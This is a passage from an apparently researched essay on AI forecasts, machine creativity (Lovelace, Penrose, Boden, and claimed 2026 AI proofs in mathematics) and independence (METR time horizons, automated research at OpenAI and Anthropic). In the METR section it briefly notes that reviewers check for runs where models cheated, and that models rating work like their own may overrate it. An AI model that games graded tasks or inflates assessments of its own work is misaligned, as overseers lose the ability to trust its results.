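Several specific predictions have failed. On Lex Fridman's podcast in January 2022, LeCun said that no model would ever learn from text that, for example, an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table. Chatbots were answering such questions correctly by 2023. ARC Prize expected models to keep needing many more moves than people, even in games the models could solve, and now says it was wrong. Its spring 2026 paper also argued that models reason well only in fields their training covers, which is hard to reconcile with Astra's play unless Astra's training covered games like these. The forum post's claim that LLMs had made "no progress" on generalisation or planning has failed too.

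Other predictions still stand. Larger base models have not learned to solve Chollet's first puzzles without reasoning. There are still no household robots or level-five cars. Marcus is right that pure scaling has not produced AGI, and GPT-5's smaller training run fits his view. Astra's notes let it learn within a game, but they don't give it the lasting improvement that an employee makes over a year. Karpathy's ten-year forecast runs until 2035, so it cannot be judged yet.

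The broadest claims are too vague to test. In 2025 LeCun said that nobody would get to human-level AI "by just scaling up LLMs" (Fortune, 2025). That claim would still hold if LLMs reached human level with almost any addition, such as reasoning or memory, and his later statements that LLMs are a dead end leave unclear how many additions turn an LLM into something else. Marcus, in *Rumors of AGI’s arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, requires AGI to be robust and generalise dependably, but a test would need an error rate and a set of tasks. Claims of "diminishing returns" also need a measure, and on one such measure, Epoch AI's index, the best models have improved faster since 2024 than before.

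Whether AI systems lack world models depends on what the term means. ARC Prize found that Astra wrote down the rules of each game in its own compact notation and used them to plan. In a separate trial where it could run code, it built a simulator of moving guards and a program that compared its predictions with what happened. This fits LeCun's description of a system that predicts the results of actions and plans with them. He could reply that a grid of 16 colours is very different from a real kitchen, and ARC Prize itself stresses that the games are closed and fully predictable, which is one reason it doesn't claim that Astra is AGI. That reply is fair, but it narrows his claim to learning from noisy sensory data.

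### Results that would move each side

LeCun and Marcus both think human-level machines are possible, but they disagree with the hardware argument about what determines when such machines will arrive. If ideas are missing, the date depends on how many there are and how fast researchers find them. Suppose, for illustration, that three are missing and that researchers find them at random, one every ten years on average. The chance of finding all three within 25 years is then about 46 per cent. At one every five years, it is about 88 per cent. Nobody knows how many ideas are missing or how quickly they will be found, and the five years it took to crack ARC-AGI-1 are only one case from which to estimate the pace.

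LeCun should change his mind if a robot controlled by a descendant of today's language models can enter an unfamiliar house and do a week's ordinary housework without remote help. Those who stress continual learning should change theirs if a model spends a year in one job, improves as much as a good new employee and loses none of its other skills, all without its developer retraining it. Marcus should be persuaded by a published error rate on long, unfamiliar tasks that is as low as a careful professional's. A high score on the next ARC test, by a model whose training ended before anyone but the test's makers knew the format, would remove most of the suspicion that it was specially prepared for the test.

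The view that computing power is what is missing will become less plausible if training runs keep growing for several more years while robots and continual learning hardly improve. It will also become less plausible if AI systems score near zero on each new test that people find easy, as they did on ARC-AGI-3, and improve only once developers know what to train for. The clearest evidence against it would be a system from AMI Labs or a similar group that outperformed the leading language models with a hundredth of their training compute. That would show that the method had been the constraint, but it would also bring human-level machines closer, because many more developers could afford to build them.

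## Whether machines can think creatively

In 1843 the English mathematician Ada Lovelace published notes on the Analytical Engine, a programmable calculator that Charles Babbage had designed but never finished. She wrote that the machine had "no pretensions whatever to originate anything" and could do only what people knew how to order it to do. If this is true of all machines, more hardware will not make them creative.

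Alan Turing answered Ada Lovelace in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950). He responded to the claim that a machine can never do anything really new by saying that nobody can be certain their own original work did not grow out of something they were taught. Others claimed that a machine can never surprise anyone, but Turing said machines often surprised him. He thought this claim wrongly assumed that a mind which knows a fact immediately knows everything that follows from it. A programmer, for example, can know every rule in a program without knowing what the program will do.

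Surprise alone proves little, since a roulette wheel surprises people too. Later in the paper, Turing made a more useful comparison, between minds and piles of uranium. Most minds, he suggested, return less than one idea for each idea they receive, but a few respond to a single idea with a whole theory, as a large enough pile turns one neutron into a chain reaction. He asked whether a machine could do the same, and proposed building one that learns as a child does. Developers of language models took roughly this course. They write the training procedure but not the model's answers, which they usually can't predict. Lovelace's remark is still true of the procedure, but it doesn't limit what the trained model can produce.

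### Penrose's argument from computations that never stop

John Lucas's argument from Gödel's theorem goes further than Lovelace's because it applies to every possible program. The mathematical physicist Roger Penrose developed it in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) and *Shadows of the Mind* (1994), and concluded that mathematical insight is not computable. His later version uses computations that never stop, such as a search for an odd number that is the sum of two even numbers. Mathematicians can see that this search will never end. Penrose supposes that a single procedure, A, captures all the ways they can tell that a computation never stops, and that A is sound, meaning that it never reaches a false conclusion. He then reasons as follows.

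1. List every computation that acts on a single number n as C₁(n), C₂(n), C₃(n) and so on. Given two numbers q and n, the procedure A(q, n) stops only if it has established that C_q(n) never stops.
2. Give A the same number twice. A(n, n) depends on only one number, so it is itself somewhere on the list, say at position k. Therefore A(n, n) = C_k(n).
3. Now let n equal k, which gives A(k, k) = C_k(k).
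4. If this computation stopped, A would have established that the same computation never stops. A is sound, so that can't happen, and the computation never stops.
5. A reader who has followed these steps knows that C_k(k) never stops. A can't establish it, because A(k, k) runs for ever. A therefore doesn't capture everything that mathematicians can see.

The standard objection is that the steps prove only that *if* A is sound, C_k(k) never stops, and a machine can prove that too. To prove it without that condition, mathematicians would have to know that the procedure in their own brains is sound. They can't inspect it, and mathematicians have trusted unsound systems before. Gottlob Frege spent years reducing arithmetic to logic, and in 1902 Bertrand Russell showed him that his axioms led to a contradiction. Penrose replied that mathematicians correct their mistakes, and that he meant the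 conclusions they would stand by after reflection. But machines can correct mistakes too, and Turing had already said in 1947 that a machine that people expect to be infallible can't also be intelligent.

Penrose's argument, even if correct, would imply little about creative work. The truths he argues a machine can't prove are statements constructed from the machine's own program. His argument doesn't rule out a machine proving any theorem that follows from the axioms mathematicians normally use, and nearly everything they have ever proved follows from those axioms.

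### Combining, exploring and transforming

Margaret Boden, a British cognitive scientist, supplied the most useful vocabulary for this debate in *The Creative Mind* (1990). She distinguished ideas that are new to the thinker from ideas that are new to history, and described three ways of having a new idea. Combination joins familiar ideas that people had not put together, as when someone compares an atom to a solar system. Exploration finds ideas that the rules of an accepted way of thinking already allow, such as a new chess opening. Boden called such a way of thinking a conceptual space. Transformation changes the rules, which makes previously impossible ideas possible. In 1865, for example, the chemist August Kekulé proposed that the carbon atoms in benzene form a ring, when chemists had been thinking of molecules as open chains, and a large branch of chemistry grew from the change.

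It can be hard to tell exploration from transformation. If the space is everything that follows from the axioms, all proofs are exploration, even revolutionary ones. The distinction is useful only if the space means the definitions and methods that people in the field were using at the time.

Boden thought that computers could create new ideas by combining familiar ones, by exploring an existing style or set of rules, and by changing those rules to allow ideas that were impossible before. In *Creativity and Artificial Intelligence* (1998), she predicted that it would be easier to make AI generate new ideas than judge which ones were good.

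### Mechanism from the inside, mind from the outside

People also disagree about whether a machine is creative because they know different things about it. During the 1997 match, Garry Kasparov worried that people behind the scenes were giving Deep Blue strategic insights, and he described an "alien intelligence" in its play. Its builders credited it only with speed, a store of openings and endings, and scoring rules tuned with grandmasters' help, not with intelligence. Moravec thought both reactions were natural, because the builders knew the mechanism but didn't understand chess well enough to appreciate the play, while Kasparov understood the chess but not the mechanism. He predicted that the engineers who knew advanced robots best would be the last to admit that the robots had minds, and he pointed out that a brain doesn't look intelligent under a microscope either.

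Moravec's second example came from mathematics. In the 1930s Herbert Robbins asked whether a short list of equations was enough to define Boolean algebra, the algebra of "and", "or" and "not". In 1996 EQP, a theorem-proving program at Argonne National Laboratory, proved that it was. According to Moravec, mathematicians who examined the proof also had an impression of creativity. The program ran for five weeks on a 50-MIPS computer, executing about 1.5 × 10¹⁴ instructions, which Moravec's estimate equates to a second and a half of a human brain's work. In Boden's terms the proof was new to history, but EQP found it by exploration, applying fixed rules to equations.

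Moravec also explained why people stop being impressed by what machines can do. People called the first computers "giant brains" because they could do arithmetic that takes a person years of training. People no longer call arithmetic intelligent, and he thought this was partly because they do it in small, visible steps and so see it as mechanical. On this view, a machine's game play or proof looks creative only while the observer can't see the steps.

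An expert's impression is poor evidence that a machine is creative. According to Nate Silver's *The Signal and the Noise* (2012), one of the moves that most puzzled Garry Kasparov in his 1997 match against Deep Blue came from a bug that made the computer play a random legal move when it failed to choose one. It is safer to ask what the machine's idea was, whether anyone had thought of it before and whether it was any good.

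### Tests on people and models

Psychologists measure one part of creativity with tests of divergent thinking, which ask for many or varied answers to an open question. In the Divergent Association Task, a person names ten nouns that are as different from one another as possible. A program takes seven of the valid ones and scores them by how rarely such words occur in similar contexts:

score = 100 × the average distance between the words, over all 21 pairs

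*Divergent Creativity in Humans and Large Language Models* (Bellemare-Pepin et al., 2026) compared several models with 100,000 people on this test. GPT-4 scored higher than the average person. The more creative half of the people scored higher on average than every model, and the top tenth were further ahead.

The test rewards words that are far apart in meaning, whether or not they have any creative value, so even a program that drew nouns at random from a dictionary could do well on it. The models tested were also several generations behind those of late 2026, so people may no longer lead. More tellingly, GPT-4's lists look original individually but repetitive as a group. It put "microscope" in about 70 per cent of its lists, while the word that people chose most often, "car", appeared in fewer than 2 per cent of theirs.

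In *We're Different, We're the Same* (2025), Wenger and Kenett gave three creativity tests to 22 language models and 102 people. Individually, the models did about as well as the people, but their answers were much more alike than the people's, even when the models came from different companies. In *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), Jiang and colleagues asked 25 models for a metaphor about time, 50 times each. Most answers described time as a river or a weaver.

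This sameness can spread to the work of people who use the models. In *Generative AI Enhances Individual Creativity but Reduces the Collective Diversity of Novel Content*, Doshi and Hauser (2024) had about 300 people write very short stories. Some worked alone, and others could request either one story idea or up to five from GPT-4. Judges who didn't know which writers had AI help rated stories by those with access to five ideas about 8 per cent more novel and 9 per cent more useful than stories by people working alone. However, the stories written with AI ideas resembled one another more than those written without them.

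The best experiment for a forecast about science follows ideas from proposal to result. In *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024) asked 49 researchers in language technology to write research proposals, and had a model write proposals on the same topics. Si's team rewrote all the proposals in one style to hide their origin, and 79 experts reviewed them. On a scale of 1 to 10, the reviewers gave the model's ideas 5.6 for novelty and the human ones 4.8. But only about 200 of the 4,000 ideas the model generated on a topic were distinct.

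In *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (2025), Si and colleagues then had 43 researchers carry out randomly assigned proposals. Each researcher spent more than 100 hours on the work and wrote a short paper, which other experts reviewed without knowing where the idea had come from. Scores for novelty, excitement, effectiveness and overall quality fell much further for the model's ideas than for the human ones. The model's lead disappeared, and the human ideas scored higher on many measures.

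This supports Boden's prediction, at least for the models of 2024. Reviewers had mistaken unfamiliar ideas for good ones, and a model trained on what people like in a proposal could learn to make the same mistake. The two studies also suggest that machines should do best in fields where someone can find out quickly and cheaply whether an idea works. Mathematics is the clearest case, because a computer can check a proof.

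### Problems with and without known answers

A machine can solve a hard mathematics problem without having an idea that is new to history. Epoch AI commissioned professional mathematicians to write FrontierMath, whose hardest section, Tier 4, contains research-level problems with answers that a program can check. At the launch in July 2025, the best model solved about 5 per cent. In *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026), QbitAI reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 per cent on a corrected set and later solved the only problem that no model had yet solved. OpenAI funded the benchmark and has had access to many of its problems, which weakens the result somewhat. Even a perfect score would show only that the machine had ideas new to itself, because the mathematicians who wrote the problems already knew the answers.

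Open problems are a stricter test than problems with known answers. The Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős left more than a thousand questions, and many are still unanswered. When Epoch AI tested models on 68 of the open ones, the models solved 2 on a fixed budget and 5 across all attempts. A model can therefore solve almost every problem that experts can already answer and still fail on most open ones.

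More spending and better models have since led to progress on famous problems. In 1946 Erdős conjectured that, among n points on a plane, the number of pairs exactly one unit apart can grow only slightly faster than n. In May 2026 OpenAI announced that one of its models had disproved this. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* calls this the first time a language model had resolved a somewhat famous problem. Finding a counterexample is exploration in Boden's sense, because it shows that the existing rules allow something people thought they ruled out.

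### The Navier–Stokes equations

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. For about 90 years, mathematicians had been unable to show whether a smooth three-dimensional flow always stays smooth or can "blow up", meaning that it reaches infinite speed in a finite time. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute made this one of its seven Millennium Prize Problems, each worth $1 million. The institute will accept a proof of any one of four statements. In two of them, a flow with no outside force stays smooth, and in the other two, a flow can break down, where the proof may use a smooth outside force.

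On 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced a proof of breakdown. According to Mint's *What is Navier-Stokes problem?*, the proof uses an outside force and covers both breakdown statements. The solution is a vortex that spirals towards a point and shrinks as it speeds up. Several terms in the equations become enormous, but they cancel exactly, so the force stays smooth. About 10,000 AI agents worked on the problem for 88 hours. NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) estimates that their computation cost between $6 million and $10 million.

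Few mathematicians doubt the proof, because OpenAI also published it in Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every logical step, and others have compiled the code. They have had much more trouble following the 166-page manuscript. Javier Gómez-Serrano, a mathematician at Brown University, complained to NPR that it doesn't explain which parts are important and which are routine, so nobody can yet say confidently whether the proof's best idea was a new combination, clever exploration or something deeper.

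It is also unclear whose idea it was. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, had been working on the problem for almost a year. According to Willison (2026), in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, they made heavy use of Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, and made a breakthrough on 15 August. OpenAI began its effort on 1 September, after hearing rumours that two Millennium problems had been solved. Buckmaster believes that OpenAI knew about their approach, but the company denies having used their prompts or proofs. If he is right, some of the novelty in the agents' solution came from him and Alpöge, who had themselves used two other AI systems. Even on OpenAI's account, the rumours were useful because they suggested that the problem could now be solved.

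On 20 November Buckmaster and Alpöge posted a 79-page paper with a stronger result, in which the fluid blows up with no outside force. Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* notes that the proof depends on a numerical certificate the pair had not yet released. Outsiders can't fully check the proof without it.

### The release of October 2026

On 6 October OpenAI published hundreds of mathematical results from an unreleased model. TNW counted 722 manuscripts in *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released* (2026), while Understanding AI counted 706 significant results. The results answer questions that many mathematicians had left open, and include a claimed proof of the Hodge conjecture, another Millennium problem, for one special class of geometric objects.

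Many of the manuscripts come with Lean proofs, and OpenAI warned that the rest could contain errors. In *After the heroes*, McBurnett (2026) describes downloading all the Lean proofs and checking that they were internally consistent, while admitting that he didn't understand any of them. His check is useful but limited, because Lean confirms only that a proof establishes the statement in the file. Someone who knows the subject still has to confirm that this statement matches the question mathematicians were asking, which takes a lot of expert time for hundreds of results.

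The release is strong evidence that a model can produce many ideas new to history, but weaker evidence of how good those ideas are. Before the release, Tao argued in *Mathematics in the age of AI* (2026) that mathematicians should place less value on being first to a proof and more on the work of digesting proofs. According to the summary of his view in *Assessing LLMs' mathematical abilities requires understanding the various mechanisms of mathematical creativity* (2026), AI was already strong at generating proofs and improving quickly at checking them, but people were still needed for exposition, publication and settling the final form of a result.

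### The Riemann hypothesis

In 1859 the German mathematician Bernhard Riemann connected the distribution of prime numbers with a formula now known as the zeta function. He proposed that the function equals zero only at the negative even numbers and at inputs whose real part is one half. If so, the number of primes below any limit stays as close as possible to a simple estimate. Mathematicians generally believed him and proved many theorems that assume he was right, but nobody could prove the hypothesis itself.

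On 20 November 2026 Alpöge announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis. He published a four-page note and 17 million lines of Lean code instead of a conventional paper. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, a post on Zvi Mowshowitz's blog, reproduces much of the note, which is unusually clear about who contributed what.

The proof descends from one by Sergei Stepanov, who in 1969 found a simple way to prove a matching statement in a setting where polynomials play the part of whole numbers. His method bounds the number of points on a curve by constructing a function that is zero at all of them. A function of degree D has at most D zeros, if each one counts as many times as its multiplicity. If there are N points and each has multiplicity m, then

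N × m ≤ D, and therefore N ≤ D / m

A high multiplicity gives a tight bound. But mathematicians detect multiplicity by differentiating, and there is no ordinary way to differentiate a whole number. Alpöge had found a simplified problem in which two different ideas worked together, and he guided Claude to a setting that resembled it. They then looked at chains of theta lifts, operations that turn one highly symmetric function into another. Each lift imitates a little multiplicity. For a weighted count of primes up to X, Claude proposed a chain of √X lifts, or 1,000 when X is a million. Alpöge singled this out as the step that would astonish other mathematicians.

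Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) explains how specialists checked the result within a day. Mathlib, a shared library of formal mathematics, already contained an expert-reviewed statement of the hypothesis. Dozens of people compiled Alpöge's code, two independent tools confirmed that it proves exactly Mathlib's statement, and several separate programs accepted the proof. According to unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026), Andrew Sutherland of MIT confirmed that the main theorems rely only on Lean's three standard axioms. The Clay institute still listed the problem as unsolved on 22 November, because its rules require publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance. International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reported that in early December the institute hadn't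 decided whether a proof that relied so heavily on Claude could win the prize.

The timing surprised almost everyone. Five weeks earlier, Terence Tao of UCLA had said that the problem needed something beyond current AI and suggested that people and machines might make progress on it around 2050. Understanding AI quotes the reason he gave in March. He was fairly sure that a proof would require either a new type of mathematics or a link between previously unconnected areas. In Boden's terms, the first would be a transformation and the second a combination.

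So far the proof looks like a combination of existing mathematics. For *An Atlas of the Riemann Proof*, Zador used Claude to sort the steps of five Lean proofs into 35 fields of mathematics. The Riemann proof spanned 12 fields, and 29 per cent of the links between its steps crossed from one field to another, both the highest figures among the five. He added that, as far as mathematicians could tell, it had needed no new kind of mathematics. Zador, a neuroscientist, warns that he isn't a mathematician and that a program did the sorting automatically, partly from file names. Alpöge also says that the code is "full of garbage" and expects most of the argument to prove unnecessary, so a shorter proof might involve far fewer fields.

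Zador compares Claude's method to Deep Blue's, since finding a proof means searching a vast tree of possible arguments. But counting positions doesn't explain why an expert found the √X step so striking. Moravec's observation about chess applies here with the roles partly reversed, because Zador, an outsider, sees a mechanism, while Alpöge, a mathematician who works for Anthropic, Claude's maker, writes that Claude "flew, and danced, and sparkled". Alpöge could admire Claude's mathematics without having built Claude, but he isn't a neutral witness, since Anthropic was listing its shares that same week.

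His own part was considerable. In a New York Times report quoted in Off the Kuff's *Has the Riemann Hypothesis been solved?*, Steven Strogatz, a mathematician at Cornell University, compared the pair to a skilful jockey on a very fast horse. The work may also have built on another company's machine-made mathematics. Alpöge's timeline begins on 6 October with an OpenAI result related to Stepanov's method and ends on 16 November, less than six weeks later.

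People working without AI might have reached the same result. Alessandro Masullo, an independent mathematician in Rome, released an incomplete draft of more than 900 pages on the same day, after almost 12 years of work. His former supervisor, Brian Conrad of Stanford, called it credible and said it took a completely different approach.

### Whether an unexplained proof counts

Creative ideas have to be valuable as well as new and surprising, and mathematicians disagree about what Alpöge's proof is worth. De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, argue that a real proof gives people insight they can share, and that the AI results don't. Conrad thought it outrageous to release a proof that its author didn't fully understand. The number theorist Frank Calegari disagreed. He borrowed the image of a library that holds every possible book, and said Alpöge had found the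 right one and taken it off the shelf without claiming to have written it.

De Toffoli and Duede's definition is too strict for judging machines, because it would make a proof's status depend on when somebody explains it. If a person had written the same 17 million lines and left them unexplained, mathematicians would call that person creative. The proof is also immediately useful because it confirms all the theorems that assumed the hypothesis, but a bare "yes" from a trustworthy oracle would have done the same. The value of the idea, as opposed to the answer, depends on what others can do with chained theta lifts, and that will take time to find out.

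Outside mathematics, even novelty can be hard to establish. On 23 September 2026, Reuters reported the company's claim in *Anthropic says Claude AI helped discover novel enzyme system*. The same month, the New York Times asked in a headline, *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?* A group in Copenhagen says that it had studied the system for four years and had shared its findings with Claude. If so, the group posed the problem and made at least part of the discovery, and what Claude added is in dispute. No equivalent of Lean can settle this, and testing whether the enzymes work won't show who had the idea.

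### What would show transformation

*Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) compares two advances in the study of equations. In 1824 Niels Henrik Abel proved that no general formula using only arithmetic and roots solves equations of the fifth degree. A few years later, Évariste Galois explained which equations have such formulas by studying the symmetries of their solutions. Mathematicians have largely forgotten Abel's original proof, while Galois's framework changed algebra and spread through the rest of mathematics and science. The machine results of 2026 resemble Abel's work more than Galois's, because they settle questions that people had already asked, in terms already defined.

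Evidence of transformation would therefore be a definition, concept or question that a machine introduced and that others adopted because it made unrelated problems easier. Jacob Tsimerman, who won a Fields Medal in 2026, predicted in July that AI would become superhuman at mathematics within a few years and would propose new conjectures and insightful definitions as well as proofs. Someone could test this by tracking machine-made definitions in Mathlib and counting how many later theorems, by other authors and in other fields, depend on them. The count would need care, because a model that writes millions of lines could inflate it by reusing its own definitions.

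Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has suggested two other tests. He asks whether a machine could invent a game as good as Go, and whether a model that had read nothing written after 1911 could arrive at general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. His company's program AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016 with the help of Move 37 in the second game, which hardly any human expert would have considered. Yates (2026), in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, thinks the Riemann proof may be the same kind of moment for mathematics. The comparison is apt, but Move 37 was exploration, since the rules of Go stayed the same. Arriving at general relativity would clearly be a transformation, because Einstein gave up the idea that space and time are a fixed stage on which events happen. The experiment would be hard to run fairly because far less text survives from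 before 1911 than today's models need. A failure might show only that the model had too little to read.

The Riemann proof could change category. If mathematicians reduce it to a few pages that contain a general substitute for multiplicity among the whole numbers, they may come to regard it as a new way of doing number theory. Alpöge says that the method extends easily to the generalised hypothesis, and Sutherland has verified the proof for one large family of functions, which is a hopeful sign. But recognition may be slow. Galois died in 1832, his main papers appeared in 1846, and the first full textbook treatment came out in 1870. At that pace, mathematicians wouldn't fully absorb a transformation that a machine made in 2026 until 2064, well after the quarter century ends.

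## Whether machines can think independently

Independent thought consists of choosing a problem, choosing intermediate goals, choosing a method and judging the result, and an observer can check each step separately. A company that decides to develop a longer-lasting battery has chosen a problem. If it decides to find out first why its present battery overheats, it has chosen an intermediate goal, and when it picks an experiment to show why, it has chosen a method. Finally, somebody has to judge whether the new battery is good enough. A machine can take any of these steps while people take the others.

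### How METR measures a time horizon

METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI models, publishes the best-known measure of how much a model can do without help. It gives models tasks of different lengths, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) explains that length matters because models often had the skill for each step but struggled to string many steps together. A long task also requires a model to set its own intermediate goals. When someone debugs a complex system, each repair exposes another fault, so nobody can write out the steps in advance.

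METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the measurement, which has three stages.

1. Skilled contractors attempt the tasks, generally with the same instructions and tools as the model. METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times, so if one person needs one hour and another needs four, the task counts as two hours long. Where it has no reliable times, it uses experts' estimates or times from its own quality checks.
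2. The model attempts each task six times, and a program scores the results. Reviewers then look for runs in which the model cheated.
3. METR fits a curve that gives the model's chance of success at each task length:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t / h)ᵏ)

Here t is the time a person needs for a task, and k sets how steeply the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance of success is 50%, so h is the 50% time horizon. The 80% horizon is the shorter task length at which the same curve gives an 80% chance. Both horizons measure the time a person needs, not the time the model spends working, which is usually several times shorter when the model succeeds.

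GPT-4, released in March 2023, had a 50% horizon of 3.5 minutes. GPT-5, released in August 2025, reached 214 minutes in METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026). The table shows the 50% and 80% horizons for later models. The 80% figure for Claude Mythos Preview comes from *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, where Naam read it from METR's chart.

| Model | Date | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
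|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 6 h 34 min | 55 min |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | February 2026 | 6 h 30 min | 47 min |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 11 h 59 min | 1 h 10 min |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | March 2026 | at least 16 h | about 4 h |

The increase from 3.5 minutes to 16 hours took three years and equals about eight doublings, or one roughly every four and a half months. The individual values are less exact than they look. In March 2026 METR corrected an error that had raised recent readings by up to 20 per cent, and some of these figures predate the correction. The values also vary with the tasks used. GPT-5's horizon was 2 hours 17 minutes on METR's earlier set and 3 hours 34 minutes on the newer one.

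For Claude Opus 4.6 to succeed 80% of the time, its tasks must be about a tenth as long as those it completes half the time. Extending its curve to 99% success gives a time horizon of only about 20 seconds. That figure is a rough extrapolation, since METR doesn't publish 99% horizons, which would take many more tasks, and very short ones, to measure. But it explains why people still check the work of models that can sometimes do a day's work alone.

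Failures also cluster on particular tasks. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. A manager who knew which tasks it always completes could safely delegate those, but without knowing that, the manager has to check all of its work.

METR's estimates above 16 hours are unreliable because it has few tasks that long. To find the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, METR needs some tasks that the model usually completes and some that it usually fails. Once a model completes most of the longest tasks, the estimate lies beyond nearly all the data, and a couple of faulty tasks can shift it by many hours.

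Fithian's (2026) statistical re-analysis, *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, used 228 tasks and 26 models and did not assume that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. It also found that tasks that take people 30 minutes are barely harder for models than tasks that take 2 minutes. Extending a model's time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. This makes the early growth after GPT-4 less impressive, but most of the growth since 2025 has come in the range where longer tasks really are harder.

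### What the horizon leaves out

METR chooses the problems and writes the criteria for success, so a time horizon measures only a model's ability to choose methods and intermediate goals. METR's contractors also lack background knowledge of each task, so a two-hour task is one that would take a new employee or a freelancer two hours. Someone who already knows the project might finish it much sooner. Most jobs also involve other people and goals that no program can score. METR found that models did worse on messier tasks, and that their performance dropped substantially when METR judged their work as a whole instead of using automatic tests.

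In November 2026 METR published a new set of measurements in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, METR added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Some abilities were still growing exponentially. But when METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff considered none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

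Designing a useful test requires deciding what is worth measuring, which is close to choosing a problem, and scoring an argument is a way of judging a result. The models were therefore weak at choosing problems and judging results, the two steps that the original horizon leaves to people. However, METR's employees were judging proposals for their own field and may have set a standard that few outsiders would meet.

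### Research work at OpenAI

In *Research acceleration*, published on 6 September 2026, OpenAI announced that it had an "automated research intern". It defines this as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By this definition, the intern chooses methods and some intermediate goals, while people still set the research priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

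By mid-August, OpenAI's agents were working 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work in its research organisation. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* warns against reading this ratio as the number of researchers the agents could replace. The ratio measures how much work people hand over to the agents, and people were still deciding what needed doing.

They also stepped in often. Over the previous six months, more than half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours involved at least one human intervention. OpenAI used an AI agent to classify the outcomes and left out the uncertain ones. An intervention could be anything from a small hint to a serious correction, so the figure doesn't measure how much the agents needed human help.

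OpenAI also sorted its agents' output by type of work. High-level planning made up a minimal share, although every category had grown since January. That small share is weaker evidence than it seems, because OpenAI measured output in tokens and a decision takes very few of them. A research director can give a team of programmers a month of work in one sentence.

Ramez Naam, a technology writer, used OpenAI's data to estimate a time horizon for real research. In November 2026 he put the 80% horizon at about 16 minutes, after raising OpenAI's own number to allow for ambiguous requests, impossible ones and faulty tools. Similar data from Google gave about nine minutes. Forecasters would infer a horizon of about nine hours from test scores, 33 times as long as his estimate for OpenAI. Naam also found that the horizon for real research at OpenAI grew much more slowly between June and October than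 extrapolations of METR's chart would predict.

Part of this gap comes from comparing different workers. METR times people who are new to a task, and Naam says an expert in the field might be up to ten times faster. Adjusting for the full factor of ten leaves a gap of about 3.3 times, or fewer than two doublings.

An 80% horizon is also very sensitive to failures that have nothing to do with task length. Suppose 15% of requests fail whatever their length. To succeed at 80% of all requests, the model must then succeed at 94% of the rest. On METR's curve for Claude Opus 4.6, this cuts the 80% horizon from 70 minutes to about 7. Naam tries to remove such failures with his adjustment, but how large it should be is uncertain. Some of these failures arguably belong in a measure of independence, because a good employee who receives an ambiguous request finds out what the other person meant.

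### Research work at Anthropic

In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic reported that Claude "leads" 26 per cent of its AI research and development, up from under 1 per cent in February. This figure covers work that the company grades as AL4 on its automation scale, meaning that Claude leads the work under human supervision. That supervision can consist of choosing the problem and accepting or rejecting the result, so people may still do both in the work counted.

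Anthropic used its own models to rate the work, and they may overrate work like their own. If they overrate it by a constant amount, the ratings are too high but their rise since February is still informative. An independent group could test for overrating by having people rate a random sample of the same work.

Anthropic has also tested how well models choose intermediate goals. According to gentic.news, it compared what a model and a person would do next in the middle of a research session. The best model's choice was better 51 per cent of the time in November 2025 and 64 per cent of the time by April 2026. This is direct evidence of progress on one of the four steps. But choosing a good next step in a project that somebody else has framed is easier than deciding, after a week of failures, that the whole project needs a new direction.

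METR spent 11 weeks examining how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. It concluded in November that the company was improving its models' abilities at well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's estimate that about 80 per cent of the acceleration came from using AI. The AI mostly assisted researchers, but METR saw signs that fully autonomous contributions would soon play a larger role.

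Outsiders can't check much of this. METR disclosed in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. The cause of the acceleration is also in dispute. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain it, but Naam cites an analysis by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano in which growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of it.

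Anthropic's employees reported far larger gains than METR found for the company. In informal polls, those with the best internal model estimated that it made them about 12 times as productive, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR considered these polls very weak evidence. In May, METR (2026) had already criticised an earlier Anthropic staff survey for its small sample and how it framed its questions.

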